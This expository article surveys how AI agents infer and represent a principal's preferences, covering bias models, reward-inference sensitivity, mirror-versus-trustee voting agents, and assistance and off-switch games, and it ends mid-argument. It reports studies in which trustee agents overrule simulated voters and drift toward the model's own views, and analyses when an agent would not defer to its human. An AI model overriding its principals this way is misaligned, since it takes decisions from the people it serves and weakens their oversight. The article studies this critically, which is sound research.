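Suppose Dana has told her shopping agent to keep doughnuts out of the house, and late one night she adds a box to the order herself. Before she does this, the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that she really prefers to go without them and a 40% chance that she prefers to have them. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the chance that she would add the doughnuts if she had that preference, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

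The answer depends on how the agent thinks Dana makes mistakes. In one model, she slips at random and acts against her preference 20% of the time. In the other, doughnuts tempt almost everyone late at night, including 80% of people who would prefer to go without.

| | Prefers to go without | Prefers doughnuts |
|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of ordering, random slips | 20% | 80% |
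| After the order, random slips | 27% | 73% |
| Chance of ordering, temptation | 80% | 90% |
| After the order, temptation | 57% | 43% |

If the agent assumes that Dana's mistakes are random slips, a single order reverses its conclusion, and it starts buying doughnuts. It takes four late-night orders if the agent assumes the mistakes come from temptation. If Dana ordered doughnuts on a calm Monday morning, the agent could reasonably go back to the rates for random slips, and one order would be enough.

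The result depends mostly on the numbers for temptation, though, and the agent assumed those. If it had put the chance of ordering at 90% for both kinds of person, no number of late-night orders could have changed its view. An agent that attributes every unexpected choice to temptation will never learn that Dana likes doughnuts.

### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

Evans and colleagues make the error model part of what the software has to infer. They describe a person by five things: her preferences, her beliefs about the world, the type of planner she is, how steeply she discounts the future and how noisy her choices are. For each combination on a grid of possible values, the software calculates the chance that such a person would have acted as observed. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every combination:

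P(preferences, beliefs, biases | actions) ∝ P(actions | preferences, beliefs, biases) × P(preferences, beliefs, biases)

They tried this on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. The people on the map may discount hyperbolically, which makes a treat more tempting as they get closer to it. A naive planner expects her preferences to stay the same, while a sophisticated planner knows they will change. Alice, a naive planner, takes the shortest path to the café, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth, a sophisticated planner with similar tastes, gets to the café by a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

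To see how much each walk reveals, suppose that donuts are worth 10 and the café 18, and that the women divide each option's value by one plus the number of steps to reach it. The café is 10 steps from the start by the direct path and 12 by the detour. One donut shop is 7 steps from the start, and the other is 8 steps away, on the direct path.

At the start, Alice values the café at 18/11 = 1.64 and the nearer donut shop at 10/8 = 1.25, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the second donut shop, the donuts are worth 10 to her and the café, two steps further on, is worth 18/3 = 6, so she goes in. Beth foresees that the direct path would end in donuts, worth 10/9 = 1.11 to her at the start. Reaching the café by the detour is worth 18/13 = 1.38 to her, more than either donut shop.

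The walks can also be used to infer how much Alice and Beth value the café. A naive planner takes Alice's walk only if the café is worth between 13.75 and 30 to her. Below that range she would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and above it she would have walked past the second one. Beth's detour implies a value between 16.25 and 30, since a sophisticated planner who valued the café more highly could have trusted herself on the direct path. Both walks therefore show a preference for the café, although Alice ate donuts. Software that allows only for random errors can't explain Alice's walk as easily, because she took neither the shortest path to a donut shop nor any path to the café.

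False beliefs can also explain a person's choices. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have wanted noodles, thought the shop was open, found the door locked and settled for the café. The software assigns a probability to this explanation and each of the others. This is more useful to an agent than a single best guess because the agent can also see that it should find out whether Beth knew the noodle shop was closed.

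In a last example, the same person ends up at the donut chain twice and at the café once, taking Beth's detour on the café visit. The software gave a 59% probability that this person prefers the café. A version that didn't model time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the detour as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these conclusions with people's. In one experiment, 120 people saw earlier walks that suggested a preference for the café, then rated explanations of the two walks. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's walk and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In another, 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing the earlier walks. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, and the software's three most probable explanations for each walk matched theirs. Finally, 54% of the 50 people shown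 the three-walk example inferred a preference for the café.

That last figure amounts to 27 people out of 50, which a coin toss could easily produce, so its closeness to the software's 59% is weak evidence that the two agree. It does suggest that people don't just assume the most frequent choice is the preferred one. Agreement with human judges is also a limited test, because the judges could share the software's mistakes. Evans and colleagues call for other standards of comparison and for more realistic settings than a small map.

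### Principals who are still learning

A person may also choose badly because she has not yet found out what she likes. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues give the example, in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), of someone who tries many genres of film before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. An agent that assumed she already knew her tastes when she made her early choices would recommend the wrong films. They ask what an agent can infer about her preferences if it sees only what she chooses and not how much she enjoys it.

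They model the person in two ways. A no-regret learner may choose badly at first, but her average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. A Boltzmann learner is noisily rational. She estimates how good each option is and usually picks options she rates highly, and her estimates approach the truth over time.

| What the agent tries to recover | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
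|---|---|---|
| The best action | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| How often she would choose each action | Impossible | Conjectured |
| The value of every action | Impossible | Guaranteed under conditions |

The agent can achieve the guarantee for a no-regret learner simply by assuming that whatever the person chose last time is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and she loses at most f(T) over T choices, the agent loses at most 1 + f(T), because it repeats her mistakes one step later.

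The agent can't recover more than that. Someone who orders the same dish every night might dislike everything else on the menu, or might enjoy all of it equally. Both possibilities are consistent with no regret and produce the same record, so any estimate of her preferences must be badly wrong in at least one of the two cases, however long the agent watches.

A Boltzmann learner still sometimes chooses inferior options, and how often she chooses each one shows how she ranks them. If she eventually watches thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%, then with β = 1 thrillers lead comedies by ln(60/30) = 0.69 and comedies lead westerns by ln(30/10) = 1.10. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that once she has tried every option, this method's average error shrinks towards zero as the record grows, as long as she doesn't come to choose any option too rarely. The agent also has to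 know β, or it will get the sizes of the gaps wrong.

A shopper who never errs shows her agent what she likes best, but not what to buy when it is out of stock. Real people probably don't fit this model or the Boltzmann model exactly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a perfect Boltzmann learner would need perfect estimates of every option's value, which people with limited time and attention don't have.

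### When the error model is wrong

Every method of this kind depends on its model of a person's errors, and an agent cannot distinguish those errors from what the person wants by observing behaviour alone. The agent will therefore always be somewhat wrong about how Dana errs. If small mistakes in the error model could make the inferred preferences badly wrong, correcting for her errors would be dangerous.

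Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that small inaccuracies in a model of a person's errors can cause large errors in the reward inferred from her actions. Their result covers actions that vary continuously, such as how much to spend. For any record of such actions and any error model, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by as little as you like and whose most likely actions were the recorded ones, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

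Hong and colleagues construct this person by giving her a specific bias. Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes what she wants, with higher numbers favouring higher actions. The agent sees her take one action, at the top of the scale, and infers a number near 1. Her true number is near 0, but she greatly overvalues a tiny range of actions around the one the agent saw. Because that range is so small, her overall behaviour barely differs from the model. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since her bias has to fall exactly on the actions the agent saw.

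They also proved a more hopeful result:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of her behaviour

The model's error here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, averaged over the situations she actually meets. The constant c is larger when her behaviour depends more sharply on her reward. The bound requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising the reward for something has made an action less attractive to her, raising it further can't make that action attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Many natural biases seem to satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where it fails.

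The limit on the model's error can still be loose, and for short-sightedness it is loosest when the person plans far ahead. That limit is proportional to the gap between the assumed and true discount factors (the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay), divided by (1 − assumed factor) × (1 − true factor). Mistaking 0.49 for 0.50 contributes 0.04 to the limit, while mistaking 0.97 for 0.98 contributes 16.7, more than 400 times as much.

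In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the error in the inferred preferences stayed in proportion to the error in the model of the person. They simulated short-sighted and overconfident people on three small maps, and players with faulty ideas of physics in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. They also recorded ten real people playing the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Software that assumed near-perfect piloting wrongly estimated where they were trying to land, and its estimate improved as its model came closer to how they really played. But the software only had to infer the pad's position, which is much easier than inferring one person's views on borrowing, schools and emissions. The "real" behaviour also came from a program trained to imitate all ten players together.

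Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers greatly but leaves the person's ranking of all possible courses of action the same. Two sets of tiny rewards with opposite signs are numerically close but rank those courses of action in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead measure error by how far the inferred reward function changes the ranking. By this measure, an error in β does no harm, but an error in the discount factor, however small, removes any guarantee that the inferred reward will be even roughly right.

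To see why, suppose a reward function includes a gain of 990 now and a loss of 1,000 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two cancel out, since 0.99 × 1,000 = 990. They don't affect the person's behaviour, so the agent can't tell whether they belong in her reward function. With a factor of 0.98, they are together worth 990 − 980 = 10. If the amounts were in the billions, the remainder would outweigh everything else she cares about. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors about how the world responds to her actions.

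These are worst cases over every possible reward function, and Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some of them could restore a guarantee. For example, there is no need to assume that Dana's preferences contain values in the billions that cancel out. But the agent then relies on assumptions about what people plausibly want, and it did not learn those assumptions from her.

The simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest that a rough error model is still useful. In many of them, software given the kind of bias but not its strength did much better than software that treated people as noisily rational. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

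### Correcting biased ratings

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, apply the idea to the comparisons that train language models. They give each comparison its own β. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a known bias, such as honouring sunk costs, explains the person's choice. A formula then turns this into a weight:

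β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

θ is the probability of bias at which the weight falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 10% chance of bias gets a weight of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02. The weight depends on the person's answer as well as the question, so someone who avoids a common trap keeps her full influence.

Horter and colleagues tested it on a large set of questions designed to trigger 29 biases, with training labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four. A small language model gave the unbiased answer 42% of the time before training on these labels, 2% after ordinary training, and 68% after training with the adjusted weights. The gain depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases it recognised with more than 85% accuracy, the adjusted weights raised the score by over 80 percentage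 points compared with ordinary training. For the four where the judge did little better than chance, they raised it by at most one point.

The labels were simulated, and every question came with an answer that counted as unbiased. Horter and colleagues used such answers to choose θ and k, and used a few labelled examples of each bias to calibrate the judge on this set. They acknowledge that letting a language model override what people say risks paternalism, and defend the method by limiting it to errors that psychologists have studied for decades. Dana's vote on a seventh emissions proposal has no such answer, so if a judge flagged her earlier votes against disclosure as biased, her agent would have no comparable way to check whether she had made a mistake or the judge had flagged a real preference.

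## Mirroring the principal or judging what serves them

Horter and colleagues' method, like others that correct for mistakes, lets an agent discount something Dana did because a model classifies it as an error. People who favour mirroring object to this and would have the agent follow her choices and let her decide whether she was wrong. Others think correction doesn't go far enough and want the agent to act as a trustee, which can overrule her even when she has made no identifiable mistake. Political theorists have argued over the same choice for elected representatives since the eighteenth century.

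### The case for mirroring

One argument for mirroring is based on autonomy. Dana's vote belongs to her, and she doesn't need a good reason for how she casts it. If she would vote against a school bond on a whim, an agent that supports the bond in her name has taken the decision away from her, even if the bond would benefit her.

The other argument for mirroring is accountability. Dana knows best what she would have said, so she can check a mirroring agent's vote against her own answer. She can't easily check an agent that votes on its own judgement of what serves her. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes such checks. The agent tells a shareholder how it voted and why, she corrects it, and it uses her corrections the next time.

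Their proposal is for people who own shares through mutual funds. Fund managers vote those shares knowing little about what the investors want. Some now let investors pick a voting policy from a menu, but only 2% of eligible investors joined a pilot at Vanguard, one of the largest fund managers. Each policy also bundles positions together, so an investor who backs most climate proposals but makes an exception for the industry she works in won't find one that fits her.

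An AI trained on her preferences would instead estimate the probability that she supports each proposal. The fund would then add up the estimates, weighted by money:

estimated support = sum of (investor's share of the fund × probability that she votes yes)

Suppose one investor has $10,000 in the fund and an 80% chance of voting yes, and another has $30,000 and a 40% chance. Estimated support, weighted by investment, is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4, or 50%. If the fund first rounds each investor to a yes or no, support falls to 25%. Fulay and colleagues allow either method, but only the first takes into account how unsure each investor is.

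AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) makes a similar case for citizens. Politicians learn very little from elections about what each voter wants. A personal proxy could vote on its own when its owner's record makes her preference clear and ask her otherwise, so she could take part in hundreds of ballot decisions instead of a dozen. In the most ambitious version, millions of proxies debate and vote in one enormous legislature. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents already deliberate for people.

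The AI Frontiers article also describes the risks. A proxy might favour the views of the company that built it, or someone might hack it. People also form their political views partly by arguing about them, so a voter who leaves the arguing to her proxy may end up with fewer views for it to represent.

People seem willing to use such agents but would rather speak for themselves. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had 746 people each try three ways of dividing an AI safety budget: joining a discussion with AI agents directly, briefing an agent to join one for them, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. They preferred sending an agent to using the single AI, but most liked direct discussion best. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and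 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

The accountability argument also depends on Dana noticing when her agent gets her wrong. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), participants personalised agents to represent them on home energy use, and some endorsed the agent's views as their own despite clear differences from how they had expressed them. Many people have no existing views on home energy, so they have little to compare the agent's version with. Dana's approval would therefore be good evidence that the agent represents her correctly on school bonds, where she knows her mind, but weak evidence on water districts.

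### Matching the outcome instead of the words

An agent could mirror Dana by reproducing exactly what she would have said. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that this standard is both too strict and too lax. It is too strict because many differences in wording change nothing. It is too lax because each remark in a discussion affects what comes next, so small errors can compound. They propose that an agent represents someone well if the group ends up with an equally good outcome, by every participant's own measure, as it would have reached with the person herself:

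representation error = largest gap between the participants' expected payoffs with the person and with the agent

The "largest gap" is the largest across all the decision procedures under consideration. When a million shareholders vote, Dana's ballot almost never changes the result, so an agent that cast her vote by tossing a coin would pass a test based on that vote alone. It would fail if the test also included a procedure in which her vote was decisive.

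Jarrett and colleagues tried the idea on records of 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a joint statement, each person critiqued the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models on some people's critiques, then had the models write critiques on behalf of other people, using their opinions and the draft. One participant worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model's critique supported the draft but included a warning against a tax severe enough to make people leave, while the smaller model's critique only expressed support.

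When the researchers replaced people's critiques with ones from untrained models, the revised statements scored clearly worse. With critiques from the trained models, they scored about as well as the originals. But the scores were a model's estimates of how much each participant would approve of a statement, not ratings from the participants. The agents' task was also easy, because each person had already written an opinion and the agent only had to write the critique.

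The mediator also tended to ignore critiques that were far from the rest, so replacing a single critique made little difference to the final statement, whichever model wrote the replacement. This is a weakness of the criterion as well as the experiment, because almost any agent will appear to represent a dissenter well if the procedure ignores dissenters.

An agent can also get its principal's preferences right and still give her the wrong amount of influence. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions in which agents for simulated people divided a budget among four priorities. An agent moved the final budget closer to the one its principal wanted when she told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or state her preferences in numbers. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on four other models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. By the standard of Jarrett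 and colleagues, an agent misrepresents Dana if it argues better than she would, though she might not object.

### Predicting Brazilians' policy choices

In existing democracies, a crude way to guess what someone wants is to assume that she agrees with her side about everything. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested whether language models could guess better. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers on a website compared pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right. For example, they might choose between investment in clean energy and a programme of subsidised pharmacies. The data cover 67 policies and 8,719 choices by 267 people.

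The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) six language models on the choices of half the volunteers. Each training example gave a volunteer's age, sex, education, location and political leaning, two policies, and the policy the volunteer chose. The models then predicted the other half's choices from the same kind of description. LLaMA-2 was right 76.7% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, Mistral 69.4% and Falcon 69.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, an older and simpler model included for comparison, scored 50.8%.

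Gudiño and colleagues compared the models with a "bundle rule", which predicts that people on the left always choose Lula's policies and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. They grouped the choices by the person's leaning and by whose policy the person chose, which gave 24 comparisons across the six models. The models were more accurate than the rule in 21 of them. When people on the left chose one of Lula's policies, every model predicted at least 80% of the choices correctly, compared with 71% for the bundle rule. The rule was more accurate in three comparisons, all for people on the left who chose one of Bolsonaro's policies. It makes no prediction when both policies come from the same programme, but the models still predicted 65–77% of those choices correctly.

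These figures are weaker evidence about mirroring a particular person than they seem, because the models had seen none of the tested person's own choices and predicted what people like her tend to want. Such an agent would vote identically for everyone who shared Dana's age, education and politics. The figures don't measure how well a model predicts one person from her own record. All six models were also less accurate for conservatives and centrists than for liberals, and less accurate for people who hadn't been to college than for those who had.

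The method was more useful for describing the whole group. The researchers ranked the policies by the share of comparisons each won. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained around 30% of the variation in the full group's results. That rose to around 75% when a model trained on the same few people filled in choices for a fifth of the others. A fund could therefore learn a good deal about its investors as a group, even from agents that often get individual investors wrong.

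### What mirroring does with an inconsistent principal

A mirroring agent reproduces its principal's inconsistencies. Jarrett and colleagues note that agents trained to mimic people carry over their biases. If Dana would support an emissions proposal in one wording and reject it in another, a mirroring agent will do the same. CIP, an organisation that works on collective decisions about AI, lists people's contradictory preferences among the main difficulties in building representative agents.

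An agent that mirrors a person accurately can even make the inconsistency worse. In her cycle of washing machines, Dana follows each preference 70% of the time. The agent predicts her best by always giving her more likely answer, which is right 70% of the time. If it copied her frequencies instead, it would match her only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If a seller offered her the three swaps of a money pump, Dana would accept all three about 34% of the time (0.7³), so her unreliability gives her some protection. The agent that predicts her best would accept all three every time.

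Preferences that change over time pose a different problem, because the rule doesn't specify which of Dana's preferences to mirror. On the first of the month she wants to save her bonus, and on payday she wants to spend it. An agent that always does what she would say at the moment will spend it on payday. And if she has no view on a water district, the agent has no preference to mirror, but a language model asked to predict her vote will still give an answer.

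Defenders of mirroring can answer that Dana is entitled to keep her inconsistency, as two students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's study insisted about theirs. This answer works better for voting than for trading, because nobody can charge Dana a fee for voting inconsistently on two measures. However, a campaign that knows how her agent responds could word a measure to influence her vote.

### Burke's case for judgment

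The best-known argument for trustees is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given on 3 November 1774, when the city elected him to the British Parliament. Bristol's other new member had just endorsed voters' right to give their representatives binding instructions. Burke disagreed. He accepted that voters' wishes should carry great weight and that a representative should put their interests before his own. But he argued that a representative also owes voters his judgment, and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

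Burke's main reason for opposing binding instructions was that lawmaking involves finding things out. If government were only a matter of will, he said, the voters' will should prevail. But members of Parliament hear evidence and arguments before they decide. Under binding instructions, the voters decide before the discussion starts and perhaps 300 miles away from it. Burke added that Parliament serves the whole nation, so a member for Bristol should not press the city's interest against the common good.

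The first of these points applies to Dana's ballot, because she wrote her instructions before anyone drafted the measures and her agent can read all 128 pages of the official guide. The second doesn't, because she set up the agent to serve her, not the nation. Burke's reasoning also gives little support to an agent that acts as a trustee when it shops. Whether Dana wants a quiet washing machine or a cheap one is largely a matter of will, and on such matters he thought the principal's will should prevail.

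The main objection is that a trustee answers to nobody while it acts. The usual reply is that voters can dismiss a representative afterwards, but Burke's career only partly supports this. Burke acted against his constituents' wishes on several issues and became so unpopular that he could not have won in 1780. He withdrew and accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, so Bristol's voters could stop him from representing them but couldn't remove him from Parliament.

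Dana can dismiss an AI trustee more easily than Bristol's voters could dismiss Burke, provided she knows what it did. Burke told his voters that he would overrule them, but an agent that casts Dana's shareholder votes at forty companies may overrule her many times before she checks. For her to be able to judge whether to dismiss it, the agent would have to flag every vote that differed from what it expected her to say.

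### What the principal would want if she knew more

In a milder form of judging, the agent considers what Dana herself would choose if she were better informed. This goes further than correcting her mistakes, because informed-preference theories count preferences she would form only after learning more, as well as those she already has. The economist John Harsanyi gave a standard version in 1977, defining a person's true preferences as those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and was in a calm state of mind. On this view, if Dana opposes a bond only because she wrongly thinks it will raise her rent, her agent should vote for it.

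The philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati pressed the main objection in the 1990s. Some knowledge comes only from living a certain way, and no one person could hold the experience of several very different lives at once and compare them fairly. So there may be no fully informed Dana whose preferences the agent could consult. Learning can also change tastes without correcting a mistake. If Dana trained as a wine taster, she might come to despise the cheap wine she enjoys now.

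Peter Railton, another philosopher, had proposed an answer to the wine problem in the 1980s. On his account, the agent should ask what the informed Dana would want for the actual Dana, rather than for herself. The informed Dana can see that the cheap bottle gives her untrained self more pleasure per dollar, and would advise her to buy it. This version still relies on an informed adviser, so it doesn't fully answer Sobel and Rosati. It may not need to for ordinary decisions such as a school bond, where the agent has to supply a few facts about rent rather than the experience of several lives.

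The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea in 2004 under the name "extrapolated volition". Fulay and colleagues summarise it as the choices we would make if we were more informed, rational or experienced. Yudkowsky was writing about a future superintelligent AI that acts for humanity as a whole, but his simplest example also fits a personal agent. A man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. An agent that understands he wants the diamond will give him box B, and he will thank it.

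Longer extrapolations are harder to defend. After thirty more years of reflection, Dana might hold views that would appal her today, and she might have reached different views if she had heard the same arguments in another order. Nobody can check which version the agent has predicted. Yudkowsky anticipated some of these problems, using "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as she is now, and "muddle" for how much her extrapolated wishes contradict one another. An agent could extrapolate only in cases like the diamond, where both are small.

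The agent could also show the person its conclusion and let her accept or reject it. Fulay and colleagues suggest this for shareholder agents, which they want to begin by mirroring an investor and later to predict how she would vote if she had time to study each proposal. They regard doing this without imposing a single "correct" preference as a key challenge. Her acceptance is weak evidence of what she prefers if the agent talked her into it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) cites controlled trials in which language models changed people's stated positions at least as effectively as other people did, and warns that users who treat a model's output as neutral may adopt its values without noticing.

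### A test of mirrors against trustees

A team at MIT tested what happens when a language model judges what serves people instead of mirroring them. *From Delegates to Trustees*, which the team presented at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, describes how four models voted on behalf of 100 invented Americans. GPT-4o wrote biographies for these 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents.

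Ten of the fifteen policies were contested, such as more immigration and universal healthcare. The team judged that experts largely agree on the other five, which covered carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. The team also wrote a reversed version of each policy, so that a yes to one meant a no to the other. It recorded each model's default by asking for the model's own view without a biography.

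As a mirror, the model read a biography and predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it scored from 0 to 100 how well the person would fare if the policy passed and if it failed. In one version it gave a short-term and a long-term score for each result, and a formula combined them. With w as the weight on the long term:

value of a result = (1 − w) × short-term score + w × long-term score

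The trustee voted for whichever result had the higher value. One invented voter, Maria, is a Republican who values fiscal restraint and cares for her elderly parents. As a mirror, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As a trustee, it scored healthcare passing at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and failing at 75 and 50. Both results are worth 62.5 if the short and long term have equal weight, so the trustee votes no if it puts more weight on the short term and yes if it puts more on the long term.

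In the other version, the model scored six five-year periods, and the formula gave each period α times the weight of the one before. All thirty years count equally at α = 1, but at α = 0.5 the last five years count about 3% as much as the first five.

Trustees that gave most weight to the long term voted more like the experts. Averaged across the models, the mirrors supported restrictions on carbon emissions for 75% of the profiles, and the trustees did so for nearly all of them. But the trustees also moved towards the models' own defaults on the contested policies, where no expert consensus could justify the change:

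| Agreement with the model's default on contested policies | Mirror | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 73% |

On immigration, for example, the mirrors supported an increase for 59% of the profiles and the trustees for 92%.

The shift mostly affected people who already disagreed with the models. For Republican profiles, agreement with the default on contested policies rose from 19% to 62%, while for Democrats it fell slightly, from 92% to 86%, so the gap between the parties shrank from 73 points to 24. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% for people who earned under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those who earned over $100,000. Because the defaults leaned liberal, a conservative's agent would often vote for the liberal side if she switched it from mirroring her to judging what serves her.

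### Good judgment or the model's own opinions

The experiment can't show that the trustees agreed with experts because they judged well. The models' defaults matched the expert view on almost every consensus policy, so a trustee that drifted towards its default would also have moved towards the experts. To separate these explanations, researchers would need policies on which a model's default is wrong and careful reasoning about the voter's interests would reveal the error.

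The results for the reversed policies raise another doubt about using a trustee to overcome a principal's inconsistencies, because the smaller models often took opposite positions depending on the wording. As a trustee, GPT-4o-mini voted to raise tariffs in 97% of cases and to keep them low in every case. Claude Haiku voted to allow genetically modified food in every case and to ban it in 86%. The published rates suggest that GPT-4o-mini tended to vote yes whatever the question. On the original wordings of the contested policies, its agreement with its defaults rose from 63% as a mirror to 94% as a trustee, but on the reversed wordings it fell from about 60% to about 50%. GPT-4o moved towards its defaults on both sets of wordings, so a tendency to vote yes doesn't explain the whole shift.

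The scores also leave little room for principle. Margaret, another invented Republican, believes in self-reliance, and GPT-4o as a mirror predicted that she would oppose a government pension for everyone over 65. As a trustee, it noted her poor health and the family she supports, and scored the pension at 85 and 90, against 50 and 40 without it. No weighting of the short- and long-term scores could make it vote no. But Margaret objects on principle, so showing that she would gain financially doesn't refute her objection. Many people vote for what they think is right for the country, which is also what Burke thought a representative should do.

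All of this evidence comes from invented voters, so no real person could confirm that a mirror had predicted her vote or that a trustee had served her. The biographies may also exaggerate how predictable Republicans and Democrats are, and the models are several generations old. The MIT team found wider gaps between mirror and trustee in the larger model from each company, which might mean that the problem grows with capability, but two pairs of models are weak evidence for a trend. Anthis and colleagues tested newer models with real people, but they compared ways of taking part and had no trustee that could overrule its principal.

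A reasonable compromise would separate what a proposal would do from whether Dana would want that. A language model that has read the whole ballot guide can probably estimate a bond's cost better than she can, so the agent can use its own judgment there. It has no such advantage in deciding how much she should care about schools. The compromise depends on keeping these questions separate, but a model's values can affect which consequences it mentions and how large it makes them sound.

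The choice between a mirror and a trustee matters more when many people use the same model. Mirrors would disagree about as much as their principals do, while trustees running on the same model would tend to vote the same way. *From Delegates to Trustees* warns that a widespread shift towards trustees could concentrate decision-making in the companies that supply the models. For the seventh emissions proposal, a mirror would have to work out why Dana rejected four of the last six. A trustee like those in the experiment would probably vote yes for her, as it would for almost anyone.

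## Staying uncertain, asking and deferring

A mirror and a trustee each settle on one answer to the seventh emissions proposal and act on it. An agent could instead stay uncertain among several possibilities for what Dana wants and let her correct it. The main argument for this rule is that the agent doesn't have to understand her correctly the first time. Any model of Dana will be wrong somewhere, and an agent that knows it may be wrong can treat her objection as evidence, while one that is certain of its model has no reason to listen.

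### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this idea into a game played by a human and a robot, which can be any AI agent. Both receive the same reward, which depends on numbers that describe what the human wants. Only the human knows these numbers. The robot starts with a probability for each possible set of numbers and updates these probabilities as it watches what the human does. Researchers now call this an assistance game.

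Both players gain when the robot learns, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot to ask. In the paper's example, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would learn only that she prefers paperclips and would probably make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, her items are worth 0.04 less, but a robot that expects her to teach can infer that she is nearly indifferent. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50.

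The definition assumes that the numbers describing what the principal wants never change, so it leaves out a principal whose preferences really shift. It also leaves out one whose preferences form a cycle, because there are no such numbers for the agent to learn.

Assistance games are also hard to solve. Most early work used about ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles an environment with about 10^400 possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee for players who interact repeatedly. Over time, the players are guaranteed about 63% of the reward the best joint plan would earn. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

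### Why deferring has value

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) derives the value of deferring from a simpler game. An agent considering an action can take it, drop it, or propose it and let the human decide. Dropping it is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to Dana with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the agent acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it defers and Dana can tell which case she is in, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The difference of 4 is the expected loss she prevents.

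The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. If U is the unknown value of the action and E means the average over the agent's beliefs, then:

- acting is worth E[U]
- dropping the action is worth 0
- deferring to a perfect judge is worth E[max(U, 0)]

max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average can't be lower than that of either alternative. Deferring is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could help but could also do harm. The agent defers because it is trying to benefit Dana and she knows something it doesn't, so it doesn't need a separate rule requiring it to obey.

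The agent may also know things that Dana doesn't, such as what is on page 90 of the ballot guide. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that the best policy can then involve not deferring, even to a perfectly rational person.

### Deferring to a principal who errs

Now let Dana misjudge the action at rate e, whether it is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e:

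value of deferring = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Deferring is worth 5 if she errs 10% of the time and 3 if she errs 30% of the time. At 40% it is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and above that the agent does better by not asking. The limit falls as the agent becomes more confident:

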